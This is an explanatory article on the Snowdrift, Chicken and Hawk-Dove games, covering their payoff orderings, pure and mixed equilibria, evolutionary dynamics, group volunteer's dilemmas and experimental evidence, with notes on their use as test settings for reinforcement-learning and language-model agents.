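# Snowdrift, Chicken and Hawk-Dove games as test environments for multi-agent AI

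## What are the Snowdrift, Chicken and Hawk-Dove games?

Snowdrift, Chicken and Hawk-Dove are three names for the same two-player game in game theory. Each player can give way or hold out. Holding out is the best choice if the other player gives way, but if both hold out, both get the worst outcome in the game. Behavioural ecologists usually call it Hawk-Dove and apply it to fights between animals of the same species. Economists and political scientists usually call it Chicken, and their standard example is the nuclear stand-off. Snowdrift is the version about shared work. Computer scientists have since used the game to test artificial agents, because it is small enough to solve by hand and each agent's interest still conflicts with the pair's.

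Game theorists write such a game as a table of payoffs, which are numbers that measure how well each player does in each outcome. What a payoff measures depends on the field. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used it for a fight's contribution to an animal's reproductive success. For a learning program, the payoff is the reward it is trained to increase.

In all three games, the two actions are called "cooperate" and "defect". Players cooperate when they shovel, swerve or play Dove, and defect when they stay in the car, drive straight or play Hawk. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the four possible payoffs as the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T), the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (S) and the punishment for mutual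 defection (P).

| Payoff to the player choosing the row | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | S |
| Defect | T | P |

The games are symmetric: both players face the same table, so one player's payoffs are enough to describe the game.

### The three stories

A blizzard traps two drivers on either side of a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car. In the version on EvoLudo, an online tutorial on evolutionary games, both drivers get home if at least one of them shovels, so one can get home without doing any of the work. If neither shovels, both are stuck until spring. In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, Doebeli and Hauert (2005) define b as the benefit to each driver of a cleared road and c as the total cost of clearing it, with b greater than c. Each driver bears a cost of c/2 if both shovel,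 while a driver who shovels alone bears all of c.

| Snowdrift | Other shovels | Other stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel | b − c/2 | b − c |
| Stay in the car | b | 0 |

If b = 4 and c = 2, the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0.

Chicken also has two drivers, who speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Whoever swerves first loses face and is the "chicken". If both swerve, neither can jeer at the other, and if neither does, they crash. The film *Rebel Without a Cause* has a well-known variant in which the cars race side by side towards a cliff. Leibo and colleagues give the game these numbers:

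| Chicken | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3 | 1 |
| Drive straight | 4 | 0 |

The order of the outcomes determines the type of game, so the exact figures can vary. Some textbook tables, for example, put the crash at −1,000, which leaves the order unchanged.

In Hawk-Dove, two animals compete for a resource worth V to each. A Dove makes threatening displays but retreats if the opponent attacks. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or is injured. Two Doves share the resource and get V/2 each on average. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole resource, and the Dove leaves unhurt with nothing. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win V or to suffer an injury that lowers its payoff by C, so its average payoff is (V − C)/2. Researchers usually assume that C is greater than V.

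| Hawk-Dove | Other plays Dove | Other plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Play Dove | V/2 | 0 |
| Play Hawk | V | (V − C)/2 |

### One ordering of payoffs

The three tables share the ordering T > R > S > P. In Chicken, the payoffs are 4 > 3 > 1 > 0. In Snowdrift, T exceeds R by c/2, R exceeds S by c/2, and S exceeds P by b − c, which is positive because a clear road is worth more than the work of clearing it. In Hawk-Dove, T exceeds R by V/2, R exceeds S by V/2, and S exceeds P by (C − V)/2, which is positive because the injury outweighs the prize. Any two-player game with this ordering is a costly cooperation game, in which each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates but would rather cooperate alone than have both defect.

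Swapping S and P gives the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous game in the field, where T > R > P > S. Leibo and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, is their Chicken table with the 1 and the 0 swapped. In the game's usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Doebeli and Hauert's version is closer to the Snowdrift game. A cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with a benefit b and gets nothing back from the effort, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. In the Snowdrift game, a driver who shovels also clears the road for himself, so shovelling alone is better than sitting in the snow if c is less than b. If c is above b but below 2b, shovelling alone is worse, and the Snowdrift payoffs become those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

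| Game | T | R | S | P | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift (b = 4, c = 2) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | greed |
| Hawk-Dove (V = 4, C = 6) | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | greed |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | greed |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | greed and fear |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | fear |

The last column uses the distinction between greed and fear in Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma. Greed is the motive to defect when T > R, because a player who expects the other to cooperate gains more by exploiting that cooperation than by matching it. Fear is the motive when P > S, because a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. A costly cooperation game has greed but not fear. For example, a driver who is certain that the other will stay in the car has no reason to stay in the car too. Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag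 together or a hare each, has only fear.

Leibo and colleagues also require that 2R be greater than T + S in a social dilemma, so that two players who always cooperate earn more than two who take turns exploiting each other. Their Chicken table meets this condition, with 6 against 5. The standard Snowdrift and Hawk-Dove games just miss it because the two sides are equal, at 2b − c in Snowdrift and V in Hawk-Dove. Clearing the drift takes the same total work whether one driver digs or both do, and the animals get V between them whether they share it or one takes it all. Doebeli and Hauert still call Snowdrift a social dilemma, because their definition requires only that a population at its evolutionary equilibrium do worse than one made up entirely of cooperators. When players meet repeatedly, taking turns earns them as much on average as always cooperating in the standard Snowdrift game,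 but it earns each driver half a point less per round in this Chicken table.

The word "cooperate" also fits the payoffs of these games better than their stories. In all three games, a player who cooperates leaves the other better off than if they had defected, whatever the other does. But EvoLudo objects to the names Hawk-Dove and Chicken because neither has an interpretation in terms of cooperation. The objection has some force, since a driver who swerves to save his own life is hardly trying to help anyone.

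The word "cost" is more confusing because it refers to two different things. In Snowdrift, the cost c is the burden of doing the work. Cooperators bear it, so it enters R and S. In Hawk-Dove, the cost C is the harm from losing a fight, which happens only when both players defect, so it enters only P. The crash in Chicken is also a cost of this kind. Someone who reports that "raising the cost" changed how players behaved could therefore mean that cooperation became more burdensome or that conflict became more harmful.

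### Equilibrium, pure and mixed

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In the Chicken table, if both drivers swerve they get 3 each, but either could get 4 by going straight, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. If both go straight they get 0 each, and either could get 1 by swerving, so the crash is not an equilibrium either. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the driver who swerved gets 1 and would get 0 by going straight, while the other gets 4 and would get 3 by swerving. Neither gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium, and so is the outcome with the roles reversed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, because each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does.

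The game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A player using a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities, while a player using a pure strategy always picks the same action. Let p be the probability that the other driver swerves. Swerving then earns 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, on average, and going straight earns 4p. The two are equal when p = 1/2, so if both drivers swerve half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Each driver then averages 2, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation, and they crash in one meeting out of four.

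A mixed equilibrium can also describe an animal population in which some individuals always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove. When nearly all are Hawks, a Dove does better than average because it avoids injuries, and when nearly all are Doves, a Hawk does better because it wins nearly every prize. The rarer type therefore spreads until the two do equally well. Maynard Smith and Price introduced the related idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is, roughly, one that no mutant strategy can beat in reproductive fitness once most of the population has adopted it.

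The games described so far last one round. In a repeated game, the same players meet many times, and a strategy is a rule for what to do after each possible history of play. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. According to Scientific American's retelling of the snowdrift story, game theorists usually split the decision into several rounds, as if the drivers renegotiated after every few minutes of shovelling.

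### Where the games came from

The oldest work behind these games, Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is about bargaining and nuclear deterrence. Schelling pointed out that two motorists share an interest in avoiding a collision but have conflicting interests over who goes first. He also asked which of two dynamite trucks should back up when they meet on a road wide enough for one. Equilibrium analysis can't answer this, because either truck backing up is an equilibrium. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, especially ways of visibly giving up one's own freedom to retreat. He remarked, half in jest, that the right of way might go to the first driver who is fully and visibly insured, because that driver no longer has a reason to avoid the accident. He defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. Schelling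 was describing the structure of Chicken without using the name, which has no entry in the book's index.

By then, the philosopher Bertrand Russell had already compared the nuclear policy of East and West to a sport of reckless young drivers called "Chicken!". Researchers soon began studying the game in laboratory experiments. *2 × 2 games played once*, an article on experiments with such games, credits Rapoport and Chammah's *The Game of Chicken* (1966) with using the game to model strategic pre-emption, where committing first gives a player the advantage.

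Hawk-Dove grew out of the question of why animals hold back in fights. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer crash antlers but don't attack an opponent that has turned away. Biologists had explained such restraint by its benefit to the species. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether it could benefit the individual, and simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. A win scored +60 and a serious injury −100, and a contestant that avoided serious injury could earn up to 20 points for not wasting time. One strategy was called "Hawk", and the peaceable one, which retreats at the first dangerous move, was called "Mouse" rather than "Dove". These two strategies alone already form a costly cooperation game. Hawk averaged 80 against Mouse, two Mice averaged 29 each, Mouse averaged 19.5 against Hawk, and two Hawks averaged −19.5 each.

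With all five strategies in play, Maynard Smith and Price reported that the stable one was "Retaliator", not a mixture of Hawks and Mice. Retaliator fights by the conventions until its opponent breaks them, then hits back. The two-strategy game with V and C came from Maynard Smith's later work, and biologists generally credit it to him, as Johnstone (2001) does in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, which extends the model to bystanders.

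The origin of the snowdrift story is harder to trace. It is often credited to the economist Robert Sugden's 1986 book. Doebeli and Hauert cite that book, but they cite it together with Maynard Smith's 1982 book for the game under all three of its names, which is weak evidence for who came up with the story. They argued that biologists had studied the game thoroughly as a model of fighting but had neglected it as a model of cooperation.

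### From players to artificial agents

Researchers test AI agents in games this small largely for the reasons that drew social scientists to them half a century ago. *2 × 2 games played once* notes that an experimenter can explain the task in a few minutes, the results are simple numbers, and changing the payoffs creates a model of a different social situation. By 1972 one bibliography of such experiments had about 1,000 entries. Researchers can also compare the results with theory. Schelling thought that knowing the correct play gives "a bench mark for the study of actual behavior", but warned that a theory of perfectly rational players may turn out to be a caricature of real ones. AI researchers have a further use for a setting in which they control the incentives. Leibo and colleagues needed one to study what social effects emerge when every agent follows a particular learning rule.

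Many of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run. The rule it learns, called its policy, gives the probability of each action for everything the agent can observe. In the method that Leibo and colleagues used, a neural network estimates how much total reward will follow from each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random. Training moves each estimate towards the reward the agent received plus a slightly discounted estimate of the next situation's value.

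If such a learner plays Chicken with the payoffs in the table against a partner that always drives straight, its estimates settle at 1 for swerving and 0 for going straight, so it learns to swerve. Against a partner that always swerves, the estimates settle at 3 for swerving and 4 for going straight, so it learns to go straight. Learning is harder when two learners play each other, because each is adjusting to a partner that is also changing. An independent learner ignores this and treats the other agent as part of its surroundings, without reasoning about what the other is learning.

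A payoff table reduces cooperation to a single either-or choice. Leibo and colleagues object that real cooperation is spread over time, comes in degrees and takes place while each side can partly see what the other is starting to do. Researchers who want to model some of these features use a grid world, a simulated floor of squares on which agents move, collect items and act on one another. In Leibo and colleagues' version, an agent saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and at each of 1,000 steps it could move in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still. "Cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies there, not any of these eight actions, and the researcher has to measure T, R, S and P from the rewards that the policies earn against each other.

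An agent can also be built from a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The experimenter describes the rules, the payoffs and any earlier rounds in words, and a program converts the model's reply into a move. In the simplest set-up, the experimenter does not train the model on the game. Because the model receives the payoffs as part of a text and has learned from whatever its training data contained about snowdrifts, reckless drivers and the Prisoner's Dilemma, its choice may depend on the story as well as on the payoffs.

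## Why does a cost of cooperating weaken the incentive to cooperate?

A driver stuck at a snowdrift has a reason to shovel only because the other driver might not. If the other stays in the car, a driver who shovels gains b − c compared with getting nothing. If the other shovels, a driver who joins in loses c/2, because the road would have been cleared anyway. A higher cost shrinks that gain and enlarges that loss, so a driver must be more confident that the other will stay in the car before shovelling is worthwhile. In the mixed equilibrium, both drivers therefore shovel less often as the cost rises.

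### The mixed equilibrium of Snowdrift

Let x be the probability that the other driver shovels. A driver who shovels gets b − c/2 with probability x and b − c with probability 1 − x, so the average payoff is

x(b − c/2) + (1 − x)(b − c) = b − c + xc/2.

A driver who stays in the car gets b if the other shovels and nothing otherwise, which averages xb. A driver has no reason to mix the two actions unless they pay the same, since otherwise it would be better to choose the higher-paying one every time. Setting the two averages equal gives b − c = x(b − c/2), and therefore

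x = (b − c)/(b − c/2).

Doubling the numerator and denominator gives (2b − 2c)/(2b − c) = 1 − c/(2b − c). The fraction c/(2b − c) is the cost-to-benefit ratio r, which is the work of clearing the road divided by the two drivers' combined net gain. At the mixed equilibrium, each driver cooperates with probability 1 − r. The table shows this calculation for b = 4.

| Cost c | r | Each driver shovels | Neither shovels | Average payoff at equilibrium | Payoff if both always shovel |
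|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 86% | 2% | 3.43 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 11% | 2.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 40% | 36% | 1.60 | 2.5 |

Raising the cost of shoveling from 1 to 3 lowers each driver's payoff by 1 point if both always shovel, because they split the extra work. At equilibrium, it lowers each driver's payoff by 1.83 points. The loss is larger at equilibrium because the road stays blocked in 36% of meetings instead of 2%.

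When c reaches b, a driver who shovels alone does no better than one who stays stuck, and the formula gives x = 0. At c = 5 the payoffs are T = 4, R = 1.5, P = 0 and S = −1, ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two drivers who shovelled together would still gain 1.5 each. Shovelling together yields some gain until c reaches 2b, here 8, where half the work cancels the benefit of a clear road. When c is between b and 2b, both drivers would therefore benefit from cooperating, but neither cooperates at equilibrium.

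The same calculation applies to any game with a cost of cooperating. A player gains S − P by cooperating with a defector and loses T − R by cooperating with a cooperator. The two actions have the same expected payoff when the odds that the other player cooperates are (S − P) to (T − R). In the Chicken table from the previous section, both differences are 1, so the odds are even and each driver swerves half the time.

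In a mixed equilibrium, each driver shovels with the probability that makes the other indifferent between shovelling and not, so that probability depends on the other driver's costs. Suppose the benefit b of a cleared road is 4 for each driver, clearing it alone would cost one driver 3 and the other 1, and each bears half of their own cost if both shovel. The driver with the higher cost then shovels 86% of the time and the other 40%. This counterintuitive result is a good reason not to read the mixed equilibrium as a description of how an individual reacts to a personal cost. When the cost rises equally for both drivers, both shovel less, as one would expect.

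### Why a population settles at the same mixture

The derivation above assumes that drivers compare average payoffs and have correct beliefs about each other. Evolutionary game theorists reach the same mixture without either assumption. They model a large population whose members meet at random, and each member either always shovels or always stays in the car. Here, x is now the share of shovellers.

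Under the usual rule, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), the share of cooperators in the next generation is their present share multiplied by their average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. If b = 4, c = 2 and half the population shovels, shovellers average 2.5, the others average 2 and the population averages 2.25. The share of shovellers therefore grows from 50% to 56%, then to 59% a generation later. The advantage of shovelling shrinks as shovellers become more common, and it disappears at 67%, the equilibrium share in the table.

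If the change from one generation to the next is small, the rule becomes a differential equation, known as the replicator equation. In its commonest form it is

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D),

where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version also divides by the population's average payoff, which alters the speed of the change but not its direction. In Snowdrift, f_C − f_D equals (b − c) − x(b − c/2). This is positive when x is below the equilibrium share and negative when x is above it, so the population moves towards that share from either side. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone does the same thing, because there is then no other type to increase. These uniform populations are unstable, however. A lone shoveller among defectors gains b − c over them, and a lone defector among shovellers gains c/2. In Doebeli and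 Hauert's Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, f_C − f_D is −c at every value of x, and cooperators die out.

Fontanari and Santos (2024) derive the equation from imitation, without genes, in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*. In their model, a randomly chosen player compares its payoff with another player's. If the other player's payoff is higher, the first player copies that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference, so players don't need to know the payoff table.

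A separate test asks whether the mixture can resist a newcomer with a different strategy. Maynard Smith and Price gave an exact definition of the evolutionarily stable strategy for this purpose. Strategy I is stable if it earns more against I than any mutant J does. If some J earns exactly as much against I, then I must earn more against J than J earns against itself. At a mixed equilibrium every mutant ties on the first condition, since shovelling and staying in the car pay the same there, and so the second condition decides. Against a mutant that shovels with probability y, the equilibrium strategy out-earns the mutant by

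(b − c/2)(x − y)²,

which is positive unless y equals x. With b = 4 and c = 2, for instance, the equilibrium strategy earns 1.33 against a driver who never shovels, while two such drivers earn nothing from each other.

The stable state can consist of individuals who each shovel two-thirds of the time, or of a population in which two-thirds always shovel. Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, points out that both give the same results in a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone, though the mechanism differs. If individuals play mixed strategies, mutation has to supply new probabilities for selection to act on. The results can differ when individuals meet only their neighbours.

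### Which driver gives way

Snowdrift also has two pure equilibria, where one driver shovels and the other stays in the car. *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games* (2019) therefore classes it as an anti-coordination game, in which players do best by choosing opposite actions. The road is always cleared at these equilibria, so the pair loses nothing to deadlock. With b = 4 and c = 2, the driver who stays in the car gets 4 and the one who shovels gets 2, for a total of 6, compared with an average total of 5.33 at the mixed equilibrium. But the driver who shovels would prefer the mixed equilibrium, where each driver gets 2.67 on average.

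If both drivers already know which of them will shovel, that driver shovels every time as c rises from 1 to 3, because b − c is still greater than zero, and stops only when c exceeds b. Until then, a higher cost makes the job more unpleasant and the payoffs more unequal, but the job is no less likely to get done. A rising cost gradually reduces cooperation only when each driver is unsure what the other will do.

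Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other shovels, and the payoff table doesn't determine who should, because it is the same for both. If each waits for the other, both stay in the snow. Fontanari and Santos note that the mixture is the stable outcome only when the game is symmetric and neither player chooses after the other. If one driver can visibly commit to waiting, the other's best reply is to shovel. Schelling described this advantage of committing first. A signal or an agreed custom can also determine who shovels.

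In Hawk-Dove, one Hawk against one Dove is a pure Nash equilibrium, since the Dove would do worse by fighting back and the Hawk would do worse by sharing. A population of animals that can't tell which role they are in can't reach this equilibrium, so biologists concentrate on the mixture of Hawk and Dove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, but that is right only for equilibria in which both animals do the same thing.

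### What happens when fighting costs more

In Hawk-Dove the word "cost" refers to the injury C, and raising it has the opposite effect. Let h be the probability that the opponent plays Hawk. A Dove averages (1 − h)V/2. A Hawk averages (1 − h)V + h(V − C)/2. Setting these equal and multiplying by 2 gives

(1 − h)V = h(C − V),

and therefore h = V/C. The share of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by the harm from losing a fight.

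| V = 4 | Hawks | Meetings that become fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 6 | 67% | 44% | 0.67 |
| C = 8 | 50% | 25% | 1.00 |
| C = 16 | 25% | 6% | 1.50 |

The animals do better on average when injuries are worse. Each fight does more damage, but fights become so much rarer that the total damage falls. The same happens in Chicken. If a crash is worth −1,000 instead of 0, with the other payoffs unchanged, the odds that a driver swerves rise from even to 1,001 to 1. The drivers then crash about once in a million meetings and average almost 3 points each, up from 2.

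The odds of cooperating are (S − P) to (T − R), so the two kinds of cost have opposite effects. A higher cost of cooperating lowers S and R. Compared with defecting, cooperating then gains less against a defector and loses more against a cooperator, so cooperation falls. A more harmful conflict lowers only P, which makes cooperating with a defector more attractive, so cooperation rises.

In Maynard Smith and Price's simulated contests, an animal that retreated unhurt scored 0 and a serious injury scored −100. They wrote that changing the injury score to −500 would favour cautious strategies still more strongly, but making an unhurt retreat as bad as a serious injury would make Hawk the best strategy. This second change penalizes the animal that gives way. They compared it to a species whose members fight only once in their lives, with all their reproduction depending on the outcome.

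They also described a case that the two-by-two table can't represent. If a single dangerous blow had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, instead of 10%, Hawk would become stable because striking first would be an advantage. In Hawk-Dove, more dangerous weapons make animals more peaceful partly because neither Hawk can win before the other can hit back.

### Turning Hawk-Dove into Snowdrift

A higher cost reduces cooperation in Snowdrift but increases it in Hawk-Dove, although the two games are supposed to be the same. Hauert's conversion explains why. Substituting b = (V + C)/2 and c = V into the Snowdrift table gives the same gaps between neighbouring payoffs as in Hawk-Dove, so the Snowdrift cost c corresponds to V, the value of the contested resource, rather than to C, the cost of fighting.

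| Gap | Snowdrift | After the substitution | Hawk-Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| T − R | c/2 | V/2 | V/2 |
| R − S | c/2 | V/2 | V/2 |
| S − P | b − c | (C − V)/2 | (C − V)/2 |

Since all three gaps match, the two tables can differ only by a constant added to every payoff. Mutual defection earns (V − C)/2 in Hawk-Dove and 0 in Snowdrift, so each Snowdrift payoff is higher by (C − V)/2. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change how the actions compare, so both games have the same equilibria. With V = 4 and C = 6, the Hawk-Dove payoffs are 4, 2, 0 and −1. The matching Snowdrift game, with b = 5 and c = 4, has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

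Under this substitution, r = c/(2b − c) becomes V/C, so the share of defectors in Snowdrift equals the share of Hawks in Hawk-Dove. Hauert's tutorial gives 2V/(V + C) for Hawk-Dove instead. This looks like a mistake, because that expression equals c/b, which doesn't match the tutorial's own definition of r.

The injury C contributes to b, the benefit of a cleared road, but not to c, the cost of clearing it. A worse injury in Hawk-Dove therefore corresponds to a more valuable road in Snowdrift, because in both cases the players have more to lose when neither cooperates. The cost of cooperating in Hawk-Dove is V, the prize that a Dove gives up. Raising V makes the animals more aggressive, just as raising c makes the drivers less willing to shovel.

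Hauert also rescales the payoffs so that R = 1 and P = 0, which makes T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, so r alone describes the whole game. This works for Snowdrift and Hawk-Dove because T − R always equals R − S in their standard tables. In the Chicken table, T − R is 1 and R − S is 2, so no choice of b and c reproduces that table. Two games with costly cooperation can have the same ordering T > R > S > P and the same equilibrium rate of cooperation but differ in what mutual cooperation is worth to the pair.

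### Are two cooperators better than one?

In the standard Snowdrift and Hawk-Dove games, 2R equals T + S, so a second cooperator makes the split fairer without increasing the total payoff.

Mutual cooperation is one of three outcomes tied for the highest total payoff, which weakens the common claim that it is the best outcome for the group. The pair only needs to avoid mutual defection, and one reliable shoveller is enough for that. The claim holds better for a population whose members meet at random and can't arrange who will work. Some pairs will then contain no shoveller unless everyone shovels, so the average payoff keeps rising with the share of cooperators until everyone cooperates. Doebeli and Hauert compare the equilibrium with full cooperation in a population of this kind.

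The rate of cooperation is therefore an unreliable guide to how well players are doing. Suppose two drivers each shovel half the time, with b = 4 and c = 2. If they take turns, the road is always clear and they average 3, the same as if they always shovelled together. If they choose independently, they stay stuck in a quarter of their meetings and average 2.25.

The tie between 2R and T + S depends on two shovellers dividing a fixed amount of work. If two people dig more than twice as fast as one, 2R exceeds T + S and the pair earns the most when both shovel. If each shoveller bears the whole cost whatever the other does, R falls to b − c. Two shovellers then earn 2b − 2c in total, which is less than the 2b − c that one shoveller and one passenger earn, so the pair does best when exactly one of them shovels.

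### Larger groups

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced the volunteer's dilemma, which extends that last game to any number of players. Each of N players can volunteer at a cost c, and everyone receives b if at least one does. Calling the police is the usual example, because ten callers spend ten times the effort of one without helping the victim any more. Even with two players, the volunteer's dilemma is just outside the costly cooperation games, because a volunteer gets b − c whether or not the other player volunteers, which makes R equal to S.

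The equilibrium takes only a few steps to derive. Let q be the probability that each player defects. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. A defector gets b unless all of the other N − 1 players also defect, so the average is b(1 − q^(N − 1)). The two are equal when q^(N − 1) = c/b, which means that each player defects with probability

q = (c/b)^(1/(N − 1)).

If each of N players declines to volunteer with probability q, the chance that nobody volunteers is q^N. If the cost of volunteering, c, is half the benefit, b, two players each volunteer half the time, and nobody volunteers in 25% of cases. With five players, each volunteers only 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is 42%.

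The theory predicts that in a larger group each person is less likely to volunteer and the group is more likely to fail. At equilibrium a player must be indifferent between volunteering and defecting, which requires the chance that all the *others* defect to be exactly c/b, the cost-to-benefit ratio, whatever the group's size. The group fails only if everyone defects, so its chance of failure is c/b multiplied by q, the player's own chance of defecting. As the group grows, q rises towards 1 and the chance of failure rises towards c/b.

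The mixed equilibrium also gives each player an average of only b − c, which anyone could guarantee by volunteering. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, report that some theorists therefore doubt whether playing this equilibrium is rational, and that the game theorist John Harsanyi's solution would have everyone volunteer. But a player who expects everyone else to volunteer would rather not. There are also N pure equilibria in which one person volunteers and the rest don't. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* describes these as difficult to coordinate on in a single round without communication, which is the same problem the two drivers face.

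In group Snowdrift the volunteers divide the cost, so that each of n shovellers pays c/n. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions*, suggest the cleaning of a shared student common room as an example. Their equilibrium condition can be written as

b(1 − x)^(N − 1) = (c/Nx)(1 − (1 − x)^N).

The left side is the benefit multiplied by the chance that nobody else shovels, which is the chance that one's own effort is needed. The right side is the share of the work a shoveller can expect to do. For N = 2, the equation gives the two-driver result. For five or more players, it has to be solved numerically. The table compares the two games at c/b = 0.5.

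| Players | Each volunteers, full cost | Nobody volunteers, full cost | Each shovels, shared cost | Nobody shovels, shared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 26% | 22% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 13% | 25% |
| Very many | near 0% | 50% | near 0% | 28% |

Sharing the cost roughly halves the chance of failure here, but larger groups still do worse. A shoveller in a large group can't count on bearing only a tiny share of the cost, because there are seldom many other shovellers at equilibrium. Zheng and colleagues showed that the fraction of players who shovel falls in proportion to 1/N in large groups, and their simulations of imitating players matched the full equation. They also gave a simplified formula for large groups, but it is accurate only when c is close to b, and Fontanari and Santos later corrected it. At c/b = 0.5, the simplified formula gives an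 average of 0.67 shovellers, while the correct figure is 1.26.

Fontanari and Santos also let the group size vary, with individuals joining and leaving and sometimes facing the task alone. A lone defector gets nothing, so time spent alone favours cooperators. In the simplest case, players are either alone or in pairs and use the same strategy in both situations. Cooperation can then take over completely once the chance of being alone exceeds r, which is one third when b = 4 and c = 2. This can't happen in a group of fixed size, because a single defector among cooperators always avoids its share of the work.

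### How people respond to the cost

Weesie and Franzen tested both group games with a questionnaire mailed to students at the University of Berne, and received 465 usable answers. Each student made one choice in a group of 2, 4 or 8, with a benefit of 100 points and a cost of 40 or 80. In pairs where each volunteer paid the full cost, 46% volunteered at the low cost and 21% at the high cost, against predictions of 60% and 20%. When volunteers shared the cost, the figures were 66% and 53%, against predictions of 75% and 33%. Across the whole experiment, a higher cost reduced volunteering and sharing the cost increased it, as the theory predicts, but the exact predictions fitted badly even after Weesie and Franzen allowed for risk aversion.

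The theory's prediction about large groups was the least accurate. In groups of eight where each volunteer bore the full cost of 80 points, 15% of players volunteered, compared with a predicted 3%. Weesie and Franzen calculated from such rates that a group of eight would produce at least one volunteer 73% of the time and a pair 38% of the time. The theory predicted 22% for a group of eight and 36% for a pair. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments support the prediction that individuals contribute less in larger groups, but typically find no evidence that larger groups fail more often.

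The effect of cost may also depend on group size. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), people played the volunteer's dilemma once, in groups of 3 to about 100, at two ratios of cost to benefit. The higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups. So the evidence that a higher cost discourages people from contributing is reasonably good for pairs and small groups but weak for large ones, although the equilibrium formula predicts the effect at every size.

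Goeree and colleagues could explain the success of large groups by adding random noise to the equilibrium, so that people usually, but not always, choose the action with the higher payoff. A little noise matters much more in a large group than in a pair. If each of 100 people independently had a 5% chance of volunteering for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, the chance that nobody volunteered would be less than 1%.

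## What sustains cooperation in these games among animals and people?

In the mixed equilibrium with b = 4 and c = 2, two drivers stay stuck in one meeting out of nine, although each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. This happens because neither knows what the other will do. Animals and people often know something about their opponent, for example because they have met before or share a custom about who gives way.

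### Repeated meetings

When the same players meet again, each can respond to what the other did last time. If each round is followed by another with probability w, a game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two players who both use tit-for-tat cooperate throughout and expect R/(1 − w) each. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets T once and P in every later round. With the Snowdrift payoffs T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0, the defector gets 4 points in total, which is less than the 3/(1 − w) expected from playing tit-for-tat whenever w exceeds 1/4.

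Occasional defection is harder to deter. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gets T and then S instead of R twice. The player gains T − R at once and loses R − S in the next round, if there is one. In the Chicken table, where T = 4, R = 3 and S = 1, the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, so a single defection doesn't raise the player's expected payoff if w is at least 1/2. In the standard Snowdrift game, the gain and the loss are both c/2. Because the loss occurs only if there is another round, defecting in every other round against tit-for-tat always has a slightly higher expected payoff than cooperating throughout.

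The two drivers then take turns. Together they earn as much this way as by always cooperating in Snowdrift, where 2R equals T + S, and more in any game where T + S is greater than 2R. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulated contests, for example, two Mice earned 29 points each, while a Hawk and a Mouse earned 80 and 19.5, so two animals that took turns playing Hawk would have averaged almost 50 each. They would first have to settle who starts, which they could do by choosing at random until their choices differed.

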